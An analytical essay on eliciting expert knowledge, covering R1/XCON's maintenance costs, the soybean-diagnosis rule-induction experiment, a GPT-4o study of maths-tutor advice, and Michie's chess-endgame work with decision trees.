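Extracting a procedure from a trained network involves only part of this difficulty. The network's behaviour stays fixed unless someone retrains it, so a researcher does not have to keep up with new products. But the extracted procedure may still omit rare exceptions, even if it scores well on a small test. Running the network on more cases helps only if some of those cases include the exceptions.

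### Savings and upkeep

*Configuration with R1/XCon* reports that R1 had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 and saved $25 million a year. The notes give no source or method for the savings estimate or for the accuracy figure of 95–98 per cent. The savings estimate probably came from DEC, which had the necessary records, and it is unclear whether anyone subtracted the cost of upkeep. If the accuracy figure applied to all 80,000 orders, R1 configured between 1,600 and 4,000 of them incorrectly.

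DEC's own experts produced the early test results by checking R1's output one order at a time. In the 1979 test, they spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about one on each of the others. These results are easier to interpret than the savings because McDermott explained how the experts obtained them.

Neither McDermott nor Polit gave a figure for the cost of maintenance, though Polit thought it was probably the largest cost of an expert system. Both described the staff it required. In 1980 DEC planned a group of 12, including five people to maintain and develop the program. Those five took about three months on average to become proficient in OPS5, the successor to OPS4. According to Polit, the group needed about a year and much help from Carnegie Mellon before it could take over. DEC later set up a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

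R1 still performed satisfactorily as it grew, but it became increasingly difficult to change, so DEC developed a new language, RIME, and began writing a successor in it. Soloway and colleagues reported that about half of R1's 6,200 rules changed every year. Wright and colleagues cite DEC's own estimates that 40–50 per cent of the product knowledge changed each year. They add that the knowledge had become too complex for one person to maintain, and that DEC divided the rules into modules so that maintainers could specialise.

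If the $25 million estimate was roughly right, R1 was probably still worth maintaining. A company with fewer orders would have gained less from the same maintenance.

### Why the expert-system industry declined

Start-ups such as Teknowledge and IntelliCorp sold tools for building expert systems during the 1980s boom. By the early 1990s that market had shrunk, and people often blame the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck.

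R1 gives this explanation only limited support. McDermott needed less than a person-year to develop a program good enough for DEC to use. In 1977, before the commercial boom, Feigenbaum had already described how hard it was to extract expertise. Because companies faced this problem from the start, it may have limited the industry's growth, but it can't by itself explain why the industry grew first and declined later. *The Rise of the Expert Company* (Feigenbaum, McCorduck and Nii, 1988) collected case histories from organisations including IBM, Toyota and the British National Health Service. These show that organisations could build expert systems despite the bottleneck, but they are a poor guide to how many projects failed, because advocates of the technology collected them.

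The explanation is more plausible if "bottleneck" includes the work of keeping knowledge up to date. Wright and colleagues thought the term fit configurators especially well, since a configurator is of little use if it cannot handle a new product when it goes on sale. DEC would have had to do this work even if its interviews in 1979 had been perfect.

*Maintenance* has the best direct evidence, some of it from outside DEC. Bench-Capon and Coenen (1992) argued in *The maintenance of legal knowledge based systems* that irregular and unpredictable changes in the law had limited the practical use of such systems. But R1 was unusually large. Software Memories' *AI memories*, a set of recollections about the vendors, notes that only a few expert systems had thousands of rules. So most companies can't have had R1's problem on the same scale, although a small system also becomes obsolete when the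 facts behind it change.

*Brittleness*, meaning failure on cases the rules don't cover, was a real limitation. R1 had names for its subtasks but no description of their purpose, so it could not reason about cases its rules did not fit. MYCIN had the same weakness, which showed when an unusual wind spread a fungal disease. Brittleness helps explain why these programs stayed in narrow fields. It explains their decline less well, because a company could still profit from a narrow program if people checked its output, as DEC's staff did.

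Customers who expected something more general would have been less forgiving. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) warned in *Expert Systems* that the phrases "artificial intelligence" and "expert systems" were encouraging unrealistic expectations. At a 1984 conference panel, published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), Drew McDermott of Yale described deep unease among established researchers despite the commercial excitement. John McDermott, R1's author, was on the same panel. These warnings came before the decline, so they were not excuses made afterwards, but they do not show how many customers left out of disappointment.

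The fall of specialised hardware mainly explains what happened to suppliers. Several firms sold workstations designed for Lisp, a programming language popular in AI research, and lost their market in the late 1980s as cheaper general-purpose computers improved. R1 ran on general-purpose computers, first DEC's PDP-10 and then a VAX, where an average order took about 15 minutes of processor time. DEC chose to reimplement OPS5 in BLISS, a conventional programming language, which timing studies suggested would cut this to about 1.5 minutes. The failure of a Lisp workstation manufacturer gave a company with a system like R1 no reason to abandon it.

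Finally, some of the methods survived as part of ordinary software. PROSE could price a proposal, place an order, start the billing and send specifications to the factory, so a salesperson could use its knowledge base within AT&T's normal ordering system. *A Short History of Configuration Technologies*, by Hotz, Felfernig and colleagues, traces the development from rule-based programs such as R1, through configurators based on product models, to mainstream configuration software.

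This is good evidence that automated configuration outlived the expert-system boom, but the way its knowledge was written changed after R1. PROSE represented products mainly as structured descriptions, made limited use of rules, and checked the descriptions for contradictions. Its developers chose this design partly because R1's rules had been so expensive to maintain. Configuration also had an advantage over medicine, because the manufacturer had designed the products and its engineering documents contained much of what the program needed.

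## Soybean disease and maths tutoring: experts' stated rules against rules learned from examples

R1's builders learned exceptions from DEC's configurers one mistake at a time. Rule induction, which derives rules from examples, offered a way to avoid this work. Feigenbaum's group built Meta-DENDRAL because acquiring knowledge had become the bottleneck in its chemistry program, DENDRAL. Meta-DENDRAL re-derived rules that the group had already obtained from chemists.

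So an algorithm could do some of the interviewer's work. The exercise did not show which method gives better rules, because both produced the same ones. To find out, researchers have to get one set of rules from experts, derive another from examples, and test both on new cases. A group in Illinois did this for soybean diseases in 1980, and a group in Minnesota did something similar for maths tutoring in 2026.

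### Two sets of rules for soybean diseases

Ryszard Michalski and R. L. Chilausky ran the soybean experiment at the University of Illinois. In their 1980 paper, reprinted in a journal as Michalski and Chilausky (1999), they compared rules written from experts' descriptions with rules that a program, AQ11, learned from past diagnoses.

The full data set covered 19 diseases, with 307 cases for training and 376 for testing. Each case gave a plant pathologist's diagnosis and described the plant by 35 attributes, such as the month, the rainfall, the condition of the leaves and the colour of any sores on the stem. AQ11 derived one set of rules from the training cases. The researchers produced the other set by having plant pathologists describe how they made each diagnosis, then writing the descriptions in a formal notation.

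### How the AQ algorithm works

AQ11 was one of a series of programs that used Michalski's AQ algorithm. Michalski, Mozetic and colleagues explain in *The Multi-Purpose Incremental Learning System AQ15 and Its Testing Application* that AQ looks for an expression that covers every positive example (here, every case of the disease) and no negative ones. There are usually many such expressions, and the user tells the program which kind to prefer.

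A small example shows the search. Three of these six plants have an invented disease, grey rot:

| Plant | Leaf spots | Pods | Weather | Grey rot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | With halos | Clean | Wet | Yes |
| B | With halos | Mouldy | Wet | Yes |
| C | None | Mouldy | Dry | Yes |
| D | With halos | Clean | Dry | No |
| E | None | Clean | Wet | No |
| F | None | Mouldy | Wet | No |

1. AQ starts from one plant with the disease, say A, and from a rule with no conditions, which covers all six plants.
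2. It picks a plant that the rule should not cover, say D, and adds a condition that A meets and D does not. The two differ only in the weather, so the condition is "wet weather".
3. The rule still covers E and F. E differs from A only in having no leaf spots, so AQ adds "leaf spots with halos". This excludes F as well. The rule now covers A and B and none of the plants without grey rot.
4. AQ sets A and B aside and starts again from C. C differs from D in both its leaves and its pods, so AQ keeps two candidates, "no leaf spots" and "mouldy pods", and continues with each. Once it has excluded E and F, the two shortest rules left are "no leaf spots and dry weather" and "mouldy pods and dry weather".
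5. Both rules cover C and no plant without grey rot, so the user's preference decides. If the user has marked pods as easier to inspect than leaves, AQ chooses the second.

The finished rule is that a plant has grey rot if it has haloed leaf spots in wet weather or mouldy pods in dry weather. Michalski called a single condition a *selector*, a set of conditions joined by "and" a *complex*, and the whole list of alternatives a *cover*.

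The two candidate rules in step 5 give the same answer for all six plants but would give different answers for a plant with no leaf spots and clean pods in dry weather. The table gives no reason to prefer either rule, although a pathologist might know at once which is right. More examples will help to choose between them only if they include that combination. R1's testers had the same difficulty with rare orders.

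### Why the reported scores differ

Michie (1985) reports in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* that rules supplied by Barry Jacobsen, a plant pathologist who specialised in soybeans, correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of 376 new cases. The rules learned from examples scored over 99 per cent, with one mistake. Jacobsen worked hard on his own rules with the help of a computer and raised their score to 93 per cent. He then adopted the learned rules as his reference and, according to Michie, was still using them.

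Michie had a stake in the story, since his laboratory had developed a rule-induction program that became a commercial product. Michalski's own group published different figures. In 1983, Michalski, Davis and colleagues, in *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, described PLANT/ds, an expert system that could use either set of rules. They tested it on 340 cases:

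| | Pathologists' rules | Learned rules |
|---|---|---|
| Correct disease ranked first | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct disease ranked first or among the alternatives | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of alternatives per case | 2.90 | 2.64 |

The first two rows differ because PLANT/ds gave each rule a score from 0 to 1 for how well it matched the plant, then ranked the diseases by score. A plant did not have to meet every condition of a rule. In the pathologists' rules, the significant symptoms made up 80 per cent of the score and the confirmatory ones 20 per cent. Within each group, the program took the average.

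Michalski and colleagues work through a plant found in August with abnormal leaves and mildew on the upper leaf surface. The pathologists' rules give these scores for two diseases:

- **Powdery mildew.** All three significant conditions hold, and one of the two confirmatory ones. The score is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90.
- **Downy mildew.** Six of the seven significant conditions hold, and one of the two confirmatory ones. The score is 0.8 × 0.86 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.79.

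Powdery mildew has the highest score. Downy mildew remains as an alternative because PLANT/ds kept any disease that scored within 0.2 of the highest and reached a minimum of 0.65 under the pathologists' rules or 0.8 under the learned ones. If this plant had downy mildew, PLANT/ds would count as wrong in the first row of the table and right in the second. The second row is a much easier test because there were almost three alternatives per case.

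Michie's figures probably describe an earlier version of the experiment, since he took them from a conference paper, *An Application of Variable-Valued Logic to Inductive Learning* (Michalski, Chilausky and Jacobsen, 1976). The PLANT/ds figures are more likely to match the 1980 paper. Marion Edwards, a teaching fellow at the University of Buckingham, studied the data in 1990 and 1991, and Bloedorn forwarded her notes to a public data archive (*Soybean data explanation*, 1992). According to those notes, the 1980 paper left out four of the 19 diseases. It therefore used 290 training cases and 340 test cases, and the PLANT/ds test also used 340.

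The learned rules did better in every account, but the margin varies widely. In the PLANT/ds test it was about 26 percentage points when only the first choice counted, and three when the correct diagnosis could appear anywhere among the alternatives. In Michie's figures it was 16 points, or about six after Jacobsen's revisions. Michie did not say how the diagnoses were scored, and his score of 83 per cent for the pathologists' rules falls between their two scores in the PLANT/ds test.

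### How fair the contest was

The scoring seems to have hurt the pathologists' rules. Michalski and colleagues explain that if any of the important symptoms of downy mildew is absent, the plant probably has something else. In their example, the mildew is on the wrong side of the leaf, yet the rule scores 0.79. Because the score averages over seven conditions, one failure lowers it only a little, even when the pathologist meant that failure to be almost decisive. One of the seven conditions requires mouldy seeds in September or October. In August this condition does not apply, but the program counts it as met, which raises the score slightly.

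The researchers also assumed the 80–20 split between significant and confirmatory symptoms and applied it to every disease. MYCIN's experts had found it hard to put numbers on their rules, so pathologists might not have supplied better weights. The researchers did try several ways of combining conditions and used whichever worked best for each set of rules. Still, the pathologists' rules nearly always listed the correct disease but often did not rank it first, as one would expect if the notation had blurred the differences between similar diseases.

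Experts had also contributed to the learned rules. Ben-David and Mandel (1995), in *Classification Accuracy*, object that AQ11 used prior knowledge that came from experts. On this view, the experiment compared a mixture of questioning and learning with questioning alone. That knowledge includes the list of attributes. For PLANT/ds, the team chose attributes that were relevant to diagnosis and that a grower could report without a microscope. It also decided which distinctions to record, such as whether leaf spots have yellow halos, and knowing that halos matter is part of a pathologist's skill.

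Michie accepted this point about attributes. He knew of no source except the specialist for deciding what to measure, but he thought specialists could decide this easily even when they could not state whole rules. Anyone applying AQ to a trained network would also need to find attributes that make a short rule possible.

Edwards also found contradictions in the archived data. In 144 cases, the stem was recorded as normal although the plant had fallen over because of its stem, and 39 cases gave a colour for sores that were supposedly absent. Most of the contradictions in the first group disappeared when she reversed the yes and no codes for falling over, so somebody had probably mixed them up when preparing the file. In her own results, correcting the contradictions raised the average share of cases identified only from 82.9 to 83.0 per cent.

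Two errors more directly affect the comparison between the experts' rules and the learned rules. The pathologists' rule for rhizoctonia root rot required less rain than normal, but all ten test cases had more than normal. For phyllosticta leaf spot, the pathologists' rule required normal or higher rainfall, while the learned rule required normal or lower. The archived cases fitted the learned rule, but a second data set from Michalski fitted the pathologists' rule. Somebody may have reversed an inequality sign when copying it, or entered the rainfall incorrectly.

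These mistakes could not have produced the whole difference, because the two diseases account for 20 of the 340 test cases and the learned rules made about 88 more correct first choices. But Edwards also applied some of the pathologists' rules by hand and could not reproduce the published results, even for simple ones. She suspected her data differed from the original, so the exact score of 71.8 per cent remains uncertain. The learned rules' high score is easier to believe, because a different learning program also scored 97.1 per cent on the archived data, according to the notes to the *Large Soybean Database* (1988).

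Pathologists had supplied the diagnoses, and explicit rules reproduced nearly all of them. This is strong evidence that their skill in these cases could be put into words, at least once someone had recorded the right attributes. Jacobsen's revisions cut his errors by more than half, which suggests that some of the skill had merely gone unsaid. But if he revised his rules after seeing the test cases, 93 per cent overstates how well they would have done on new plants.

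A learned rule may also differ from the knowledge the pathologist couldn't put into words. One of AQ's rules for purple seed stain has two alternatives, and the second requires only that the leaves are normal and the seeds are abnormal but of normal size, with no condition about purple or any other discolouration. Those three conditions were enough to distinguish purple seed stain from the other diseases in the data. A pathologist describing the disease would hardly leave out the colour, and would be less likely to confuse it with a seed disease that was not in the training cases.

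### What people say and what they do

The soybean experiment showed that learned rules diagnosed disease better than the rules the pathologists had stated. It could not show that learned rules were better than the pathologists themselves, because it treated their diagnoses as correct. Later tests by Michalski's group compared learned rules with specialists' actual judgements and found them about equally accurate. AQ15, a successor to AQ11, predicted whether breast cancer would recur within five years with 60 to 68 per cent accuracy, depending on how far the researchers had shortened its rules. Five specialists averaged 64 per cent. For locating a primary tumour, AQ15's longer rule sets scored 39 to 41 per cent, and four oncologists averaged 42 per cent.

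Ben-David and Mandel tested more directly how stating rules differs from making judgments. They asked business students to grade 100 imaginary lecturers on a five-point scale, given each lecturer's ratings on four qualities such as teaching methodology. The students then wrote rules to reproduce their own grades. Of the 39 who did the grading, 14 wrote rules they were satisfied with. Most of the students finished grading in less than 20 minutes, but most of the 14 took over an hour to write their rules.

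The researchers trained a neural network on 70 per cent of each student's grades and tested it on the rest. Its mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predicted and actual grades, was 0.32. The students' own rules had an error of 1.27, roughly equivalent to being off by a full grade each time. The network was more accurate than the rules for all 14 students. A regression equation, a much simpler formula fitted to the same grades, was more accurate than the rules for 13.

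The regression result is the more interesting of the two. If a simple formula can predict the grades the students gave, those grades did not depend on anything too complicated to write down. Yet the students could not accurately state how they graded, even though an observer could easily work it out.

Ben-David and Mandel point out, however, that grading lecturers on four qualities may need no expertise, and that the students were inexperienced decision-makers. The students' first attempt at the rules was also final, whereas a knowledge engineer would have kept refining them.

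### Inferring tutors' decisions from their replies

Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, ran a similar comparison with a language model in place of AQ11. The skill they studied was replying to a child who has just made a maths mistake. In one conversation, the tutor asks for the value of 6 times 9 + 2 and the student answers 99. The tutor could work through the sum, or ask for 6 times 9 first and leave the student to find the error.

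Wang and colleagues had collected 700 of these conversations for a project published in 2024. Each ended with a mistake by a student in the first to fifth grade, a novice tutor's reply, and the reply an expert teacher would have given instead. They also interviewed four expert maths tutors using cognitive task analysis, a set of structured methods for drawing out the steps and decisions in a task. This led to a three-step framework in which the tutor identifies the student's error, chooses one of ten strategies, and then identifies which of ten intentions is behind that strategy.

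Cho and colleagues used GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. They gave it 320 of the conversations, as many as it could process at once, and prompted it to extract the thinking process of expert maths teachers. It produced a list of decision steps. For comparison, they had it write a second list without seeing any conversations. A third list was based on the conversations but had to have exactly three steps, like the experts' framework.

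The first study tested whether the lists improved GPT-4o's own replies to 122 new mistakes. In the second, paid online participants with no experience of maths tutoring read one of the lists or the framework, saw three worked examples, and replied to five mistakes each. After exclusions, each group had 85 to 99 people. GPT-4o graded every reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring, and in the first study also for sounding human. The second study measured the gap between the grades for the expert's reply and the novice's reply to the same mistake.

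| Guidance | GPT-4o's gain over no guidance | Novices' gap to experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.84 |
| Framework from four experts | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's list, without conversations | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's list, with conversations, three steps | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o's list, with conversations, any number of steps | 0.72 | −0.09 |

The list in the last row did best in both studies. In the first, replies based on it scored 0.246 points higher than replies based on the experts' framework (p = 0.0044). In the second, the gap between experts and novices was 0.517 points smaller with the list than with the framework (p < 0.01). The novices' slightly negative gap does not prove that they had caught up with the experts, because the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.78 to 0.61. Neither of the other two lists did significantly better than the framework in either study.

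### GPT-4o as author and judge

GPT-4o wrote the lists, wrote the replies in the first study and graded the replies in both. A list could therefore score well by encouraging replies that GPT-4o grades highly, whether or not they would help a child. Cho and colleagues replicated their main findings with other language models as graders, so a quirk of GPT-4o is a less likely explanation, though language models from different companies may well favour similar replies.

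The first study's results give a reason for caution about the grades. With the best list, GPT-4o's replies scored 0.716 points higher than its replies without guidance and 0.675 points higher than the expert teachers' replies, so the unguided replies were only about 0.04 points behind the experts'. When the student answered 99, GPT-4o without guidance worked out the whole sum and said the answer was 56. The researchers had worded their definition of usefulness specifically to discourage such replies. Either GPT-4o is nearly as good at tutoring as an expert before it receives any advice, or the grades leave out much of what makes the experts good.

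To check GPT-4o's ratings, eight experienced tutors rated 40 replies without knowing where they came from. The replies came from the five kinds of guidance in the first study, the novice tutors and the experts. There were too few from each source to show whether human judges would have found the same advantage for the best list. No student received the new replies, so the studies did not measure whether the advice improves learning.

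### Encouragement and the form of the advice

Most of the novices' gain was in caring. With the best list, the gap in caring was 0.818 points smaller than with the framework, while the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant (p = 0.646). The overall gap is the average of the caring and usefulness gaps, so the list's overall advantage of 0.517 points implies a difference of only about 0.2 points in usefulness. In the first study, the advantage was also clear in caring but smaller and uncertain in usefulness.

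The contents of the advice largely explain this. The best list tells the tutor to begin with a step called "Acknowledge the Student's Effort" and to end with encouragement, so a beginner who follows it will praise the student every time. In the experts' framework, "Encourage the student" and "Motivate the student" are two of the twenty options, and a beginner will praise the student only after choosing one of them.

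So the experts had considered encouragement, but their framework recorded it in a form that was less likely to affect what a novice wrote. Wang's group set out to model how experts decide, and may not have written the framework as a handout for first-time tutors. Someone writing such a handout from the same four interviews could have made encouragement a separate step.

The three-step list supports this explanation. GPT-4o had access to the same conversations when it wrote that list, but none of the three steps was specifically about caring, and novices who used the list did no better than those with the framework. Cho and colleagues conclude that a fixed structure kept GPT-4o from expressing the finer points of what the experts did. Beginners may also just do better with a longer list of definite instructions.

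Format can't be the whole explanation, though. The list that GPT-4o wrote without seeing conversations could have any number of steps and included two about caring, but it did no better than the framework. One of those steps was to consider the student's confidence and motivation, which is less specific than acknowledging the student's effort. Seeing how experts replied may have led GPT-4o to phrase the point as something to write.

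Cho and colleagues take their results as support for Polanyi's remark that we can know more than we can tell, but the evidence is rather weak. "Acknowledge the student's effort" is advice that many teachers could give if asked how to begin a reply. GPT-4o also matched the four experts' framework without seeing any conversations, presumably because its training data contained plenty of published teaching advice. Other people had already put at least some of what a tutor needs to know into words.

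A fairer test of what experts can put into words would let them correct their advice after reading the novices' replies, as Jacobsen corrected his rules and DEC's configurers corrected R1. Experts who saw a page of accurate but brusque replies would probably notice what was missing. Researchers could then compare the revised advice with GPT-4o's list.

Even a better comparison of this kind would not measure how accurately a list describes the experts. In the soybean experiment, rules scored well when they gave the same diagnosis as a pathologist. In the tutoring studies, a reply could score well by differing from the expert's, and replies based on the best list scored higher than the experts' own. That list may be good advice for a beginner but a poor account of how those teachers decide what to say.

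## Chess endgames: learned rules that are accurate but hard to read

In the soybean experiment, learned rules did better than the rules the pathologists had stated. Donald Michie, who led an artificial intelligence laboratory in Edinburgh, thought the gap would be wider for harder skills. Much of his evidence came from chess endgames, in which only a few pieces remain. A computer can work out the correct result of every position in a small endgame, so researchers can check a rule on every possible case.

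### Michie's argument from apprenticeship

In 1985 Michie distinguished an expert's know-how from "say-how", the part the expert can put into words. He accepted that turning know-how into say-how was the bottleneck, then considered whether it was equally narrow for every skill. If it was, a harder job would take engineers longer, but they would eventually finish. But if experts know a larger share of a harder skill only intuitively, interviews will fail beyond some level of difficulty, no matter how long they continue.

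Michie believed that the harder a skill was, the smaller the share of it experts could state, and that interviewers reached the inaccessible part "surprisingly soon". His remedy was based on how a master trains an apprentice. The master mostly presents a graded series of examples, and the apprentice works out the rest. A program with a good algorithm for learning from examples could take the apprentice's place. The expert could still edit the resulting rules but would convey most of the knowledge through examples.

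The evidence for the central claim is thin. Michie wrote that his laboratory's "quite extensive tests" had been conclusive, but he did not describe them or cite a report. His laboratory's method was also on sale as Expert-Ease, a package for the IBM Personal Computer.

Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, make the claim more cautiously, writing only that it "seems" to be so. They also asked 13 grandmasters to comment on a 71-move win in the ending of queen against two bishops. Only three responded, and all three asked the researchers to keep their comments private. Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the complexity had awed the grandmasters, but those who didn't reply may have had other reasons. A computer had also just shown that the textbooks were wrong about this ending, so perhaps nobody was an expert in it. The episode is therefore weak evidence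 about whether people can explain what they do well.

A direct test of Michie's claim would take several skills of increasing difficulty and measure how much of each skill an expert's stated rules could reproduce. Shapiro (1983), in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, a thesis from Michie's group, allows a rough comparison of two. Chess manuals had only vague and incomplete rules for king and pawn against king, but programmers had written working programs for it, some with errors. Shapiro knew of no written rules for king and pawn against king and rook, and the masters he consulted thought nobody could ever write a complete set by hand. The comparison fits Michie's claim, but it covers only two endings, and the evidence for the harder one is partly the masters' opinion.

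### How ID3 builds a decision tree

Michie's group derived rules using ID3, an algorithm by the Sydney computer scientist Ross Quinlan. Quinlan was visiting Stanford in 1978 when he tried a programming exercise that Michie had set for a class there. He extended a method that the psychologist Earl Hunt had published in the 1960s.

ID3 produces a decision tree, a set of questions in which each answer leads either to another question or to a classification. It starts with all the examples and looks for the question that best separates them, whereas AQ, the algorithm behind the soybean rules, builds a rule outwards from one positive example.

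It measures how mixed a group is by its entropy. If a share *p* of the positions are won and the rest are lost, the entropy in bits is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

Entropy is 1 when the group is evenly divided and 0 when every position has the same result. The information gain of a question is the entropy before the question minus the average entropy of the groups the question creates, weighted by group size.

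Suppose there are eight positions, four won and four lost, and one possible question is whether Black's king is on the edge of the board:

1. Before the question, *p* is 0.5 and the entropy is 1 bit.
2. Four positions have the king on the edge, of which three are won and one is lost. The other four have one won and three lost. Each group has an entropy of −0.75 log₂ 0.75 − 0.25 log₂ 0.25, which is about 0.81.
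3. The groups are the same size, so the average is also 0.81. The gain is 1 − 0.81, or about 0.19 bits.

Another question might separate two won positions from the other six, of which two are won and four are lost. The first group has an entropy of 0 and the second about 0.92, so the weighted average is 0.69 and the gain is 0.31. ID3 would choose this question. Guessing the more common result in each group gets six of the eight positions right with either question, but the second question leaves one group containing only won positions.

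ID3 repeats the process within each group until every position in a group has the same result. If two examples have identical attributes but opposite results, no question can separate them, and ID3 reports a clash. A clash means that an example is wrong or an attribute is missing.

For a large collection of examples, ID3 builds a tree from a small working set, looks for examples that the tree gets wrong, and adds some of them to the set. It then discards the tree and builds a new one. A hard case may take about 20 rounds.

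Quinlan applied ID3 to endings with king and rook against king and knight. In one problem, the tree had to decide whether the side with the rook could make a move that guaranteed either checkmate or the capture of the knight on its next turn. Chess masters could take half a minute over such a position and occasionally got it wrong. ID3 took 34 seconds to build a tree of 177 nodes, including verdicts, from 715 examples described by 49 attributes. The resulting program ran five times faster than the best one Quinlan could write by hand, which had taken him months. Michie acknowledged that the 34 seconds did not include the human work of choosing the attributes.

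A chess master looked at the tree and could not understand any part of it. Michie thought this might not matter in some applications but would be dangerous in a nuclear power station. Shapiro gives a milder example from a Dutch steel mill, where the operators did not understand a new automatic control system. They stood back until something was clearly going wrong, then intervened too late, and productivity fell below that of mills with traditional controls.

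### Shapiro's hierarchy of chess concepts

Alen Shapiro wanted a rule that was complete, correct and "brain-compatible", meaning that a person could understand it and apply it mentally to any position. In his harder ending, White has a king and a pawn against Black's king and rook. The pawn is on a7 (the leftmost column and seventh row from White's side), one step from promotion, when it can become a queen. The rule must determine whether White, who moves next, can win from each of the 209,718 legal positions.

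Shapiro described these positions by 36 attributes, such as whether White can safely capture the rook. Many positions have the same values for all 36, so there are only 3,196 different descriptions. ID3 needed just 175 examples to produce a tree that classified every position correctly. But the tree had 83 nodes and was hard for people to read. Michie calls it an endgame theory for Martians in *Problem Decomposition and the Learning of Skills*.

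Shapiro then used what he called structured induction. With help from chess experts, he divided the problem into nine smaller ones and had ID3 learn a separate tree for each. The top tree gives this rule, in slightly simplified wording:

White wins if White can capture the black rook safely, or if none of the following is true:

- Black has a simple way to delay the pawn's promotion.
- A black piece controls the promotion square.
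- White's king is in stalemate (not in check but unable to move).
- Black has a good delayed skewer threat.

A skewer attacks a valuable piece that has to move, exposing another piece behind it. A program can check directly for stalemate and control of the promotion square. The other two conditions on the list, the delay and the skewer threat, have their own trees on the second level. The tree for a delay refers to concepts such as a threat of checkmate or a double attack, which have trees on the third level. The fourth level consists of two more concepts.

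Suppose White's king is on g8 and the pawn on a7, while Black's king is on c7 and the rook on d4. If White promotes the pawn on a8, the rook moves to d8, where it attacks both the king and the new queen. Black's king protects the rook, so White's best option is to trade the queen for it. Only the two kings remain, and the game is a draw. This double attack counts as a simple delay, so the top rule classifies the position as one White does not win. A player can follow this explanation without looking at the tree that detects double attacks.

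In *Structured and Unstructured Induction with EDAGs*, Gaines counts 122 nodes across the nine trees, 39 more than in the single tree. The hierarchy was easier to read despite being larger. Each tree used no more than seven attributes and answered a question that a chess player might ask.

### How the master and the algorithm divided the work

Danny Kopec, a former Scottish champion, acted as an expert for this ending. According to Michie, the interviewer showed the expert a position and asked what he needed to know about it to decide the result. The interviewer listed the answers and repeated the question with other positions until the list stopped growing, usually at about half a dozen items.

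The expert could not explain, in a form that anyone could program, how he combined the items to reach a verdict. So he judged example positions, and ID3 found a combination that reproduced his judgements. If an item on the list was too complicated to program directly, it became a new problem with its own list and examples. In this way the expert named eight intermediate concepts, and ID3 learned a tree for each.

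Shapiro found that experts were bad at supplying a complete set of examples in advance. They did better when they could illustrate one point at a time in response to the program's mistakes, so he wrote an interactive version of ID3. Experts had corrected MYCIN and R1 in much the same way, but by stating new rules, whereas Shapiro's experts needed only to supply new examples.

The masters knew which features mattered and could judge a position, but they could not state the rule that connected the features to their judgments. ID3 could find such a rule, so this knowledge was possible to state, though hard. Some of it may only have gone unstated, and a master might have given better rules after seeing his first ones fail, as DEC's configurers did.

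Michie reports that endgame specialists who questioned the finished system felt that it understood this ending better than they did at every level. Michie (1986), in *Technology Lecture. The Superarticulacy Phenomenon in the Context of Software Manufacture*, used the term "superarticulacy" for a program's ability to explain a skill more fully than the experts it learned from. The specialists' reaction is encouraging, but it is only an impression. It would have been more convincing if players had judged new positions more accurately after studying the rules. Shapiro's thesis includes a tutorial manual for this ending that researchers could have used in such a test.

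### Was the hierarchy necessary?

Gaines later reanalysed Shapiro's data with Induct, a program that expresses rules as default answers with conditions that overturn them. These exceptions can have exceptions of their own. In one of Quinlan's simpler rook-against-knight problems, the default answer, that the game was safe, was correct in 613 of 647 cases, and the other 34 were exceptions. DEC's configurers had described a similar pattern of defaults and exceptions in their work.

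Gaines gave Induct the 3,196 descriptions but not the hierarchy. It produced a single structure about as simple as the one he derived from Shapiro's nine trees, and the main parts of the two were very similar. He concluded that the experts' knowledge lay mainly in the attributes and less in how they had divided the problem.

This usefully corrects Michie's account, but Gaines did not test whether players could use his version. He judged it by its size and its resemblance to the experts' version, which handled 53 exceptional cases differently. The form of the rules also mattered. Duce, another program, had divided the same problem into 13 parts under human control, and its solution needed 553 rules.

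### Recognising illegal positions

A simpler chess problem shows more directly how much depends on the attributes. Suppose someone places a white king, a white rook and a black king on the board at random, and it is White's turn. The position is illegal if two pieces are on the same square, if the kings are next to each other, or if Black's king is in check, since Black would have had to get out of check before White could move. About a third of the 262,144 possible arrangements are illegal.

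Michie and his colleagues presented each position as six numbers, the column and row of each piece, and labelled it legal or illegal. People who saw only these numbers had not found the rule after several hours. Jane Mitchell, a professional data analyst at Strathclyde University, found a complete and correct rule in two days using statistical methods of her choice. Decision trees learned from 700 examples scored no better than 67 per cent, the same as calling every position legal.

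Michie and Bain then added 15 attributes, the differences between each pair of the six numbers. The same algorithm now classified about 98 per cent of new positions correctly. The differences added no new information, but they made important relations easy to test. For example, if the rook and Black's king are in the same column, the difference between their column numbers is zero. Without that attribute, the tree needs a separate branch for each of the eight columns to test this.

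The new trees were accurate, but they had 40 to 50 nodes and Michie still found them opaque. Differences are closer than coordinates to how a player thinks about the board, but they are not chess concepts. To detect that the kings are adjacent, for example, a tree has to test that the column and row differences are both between −1 and 1, which takes up to four questions. Whether the rook gives check also depends on the position of White's king, which may be in the way.

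CIGOL, a program that could express relations between pieces, produced much clearer rules. Michie and his colleagues trained it on five sets of 100 positions. All five resulting rule sets were short and explicit, though incomplete, and the best scored 91 per cent.

Michie and Hayes-Michie show how CIGOL could also extend its own vocabulary. The user entered two illegal positions, both with the rook on h1. The kings were on c4 and d5 in the first and on c5 and d6 in the second. CIGOL first suggested that every position with the kings in those two columns and the rook on h1 was illegal, and the user rejected this. It then proposed a new relation that held between 4 and 5 and between 5 and 6, and labelled it "p39". When it prompted the user for a better name, the user typed "adjacent".

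CIGOL could propose a useful concept, but the user had to reject bad suggestions as well as choose a name. In a mode that accepted every suggestion automatically, the program usually adopted some incorrect generalisations.

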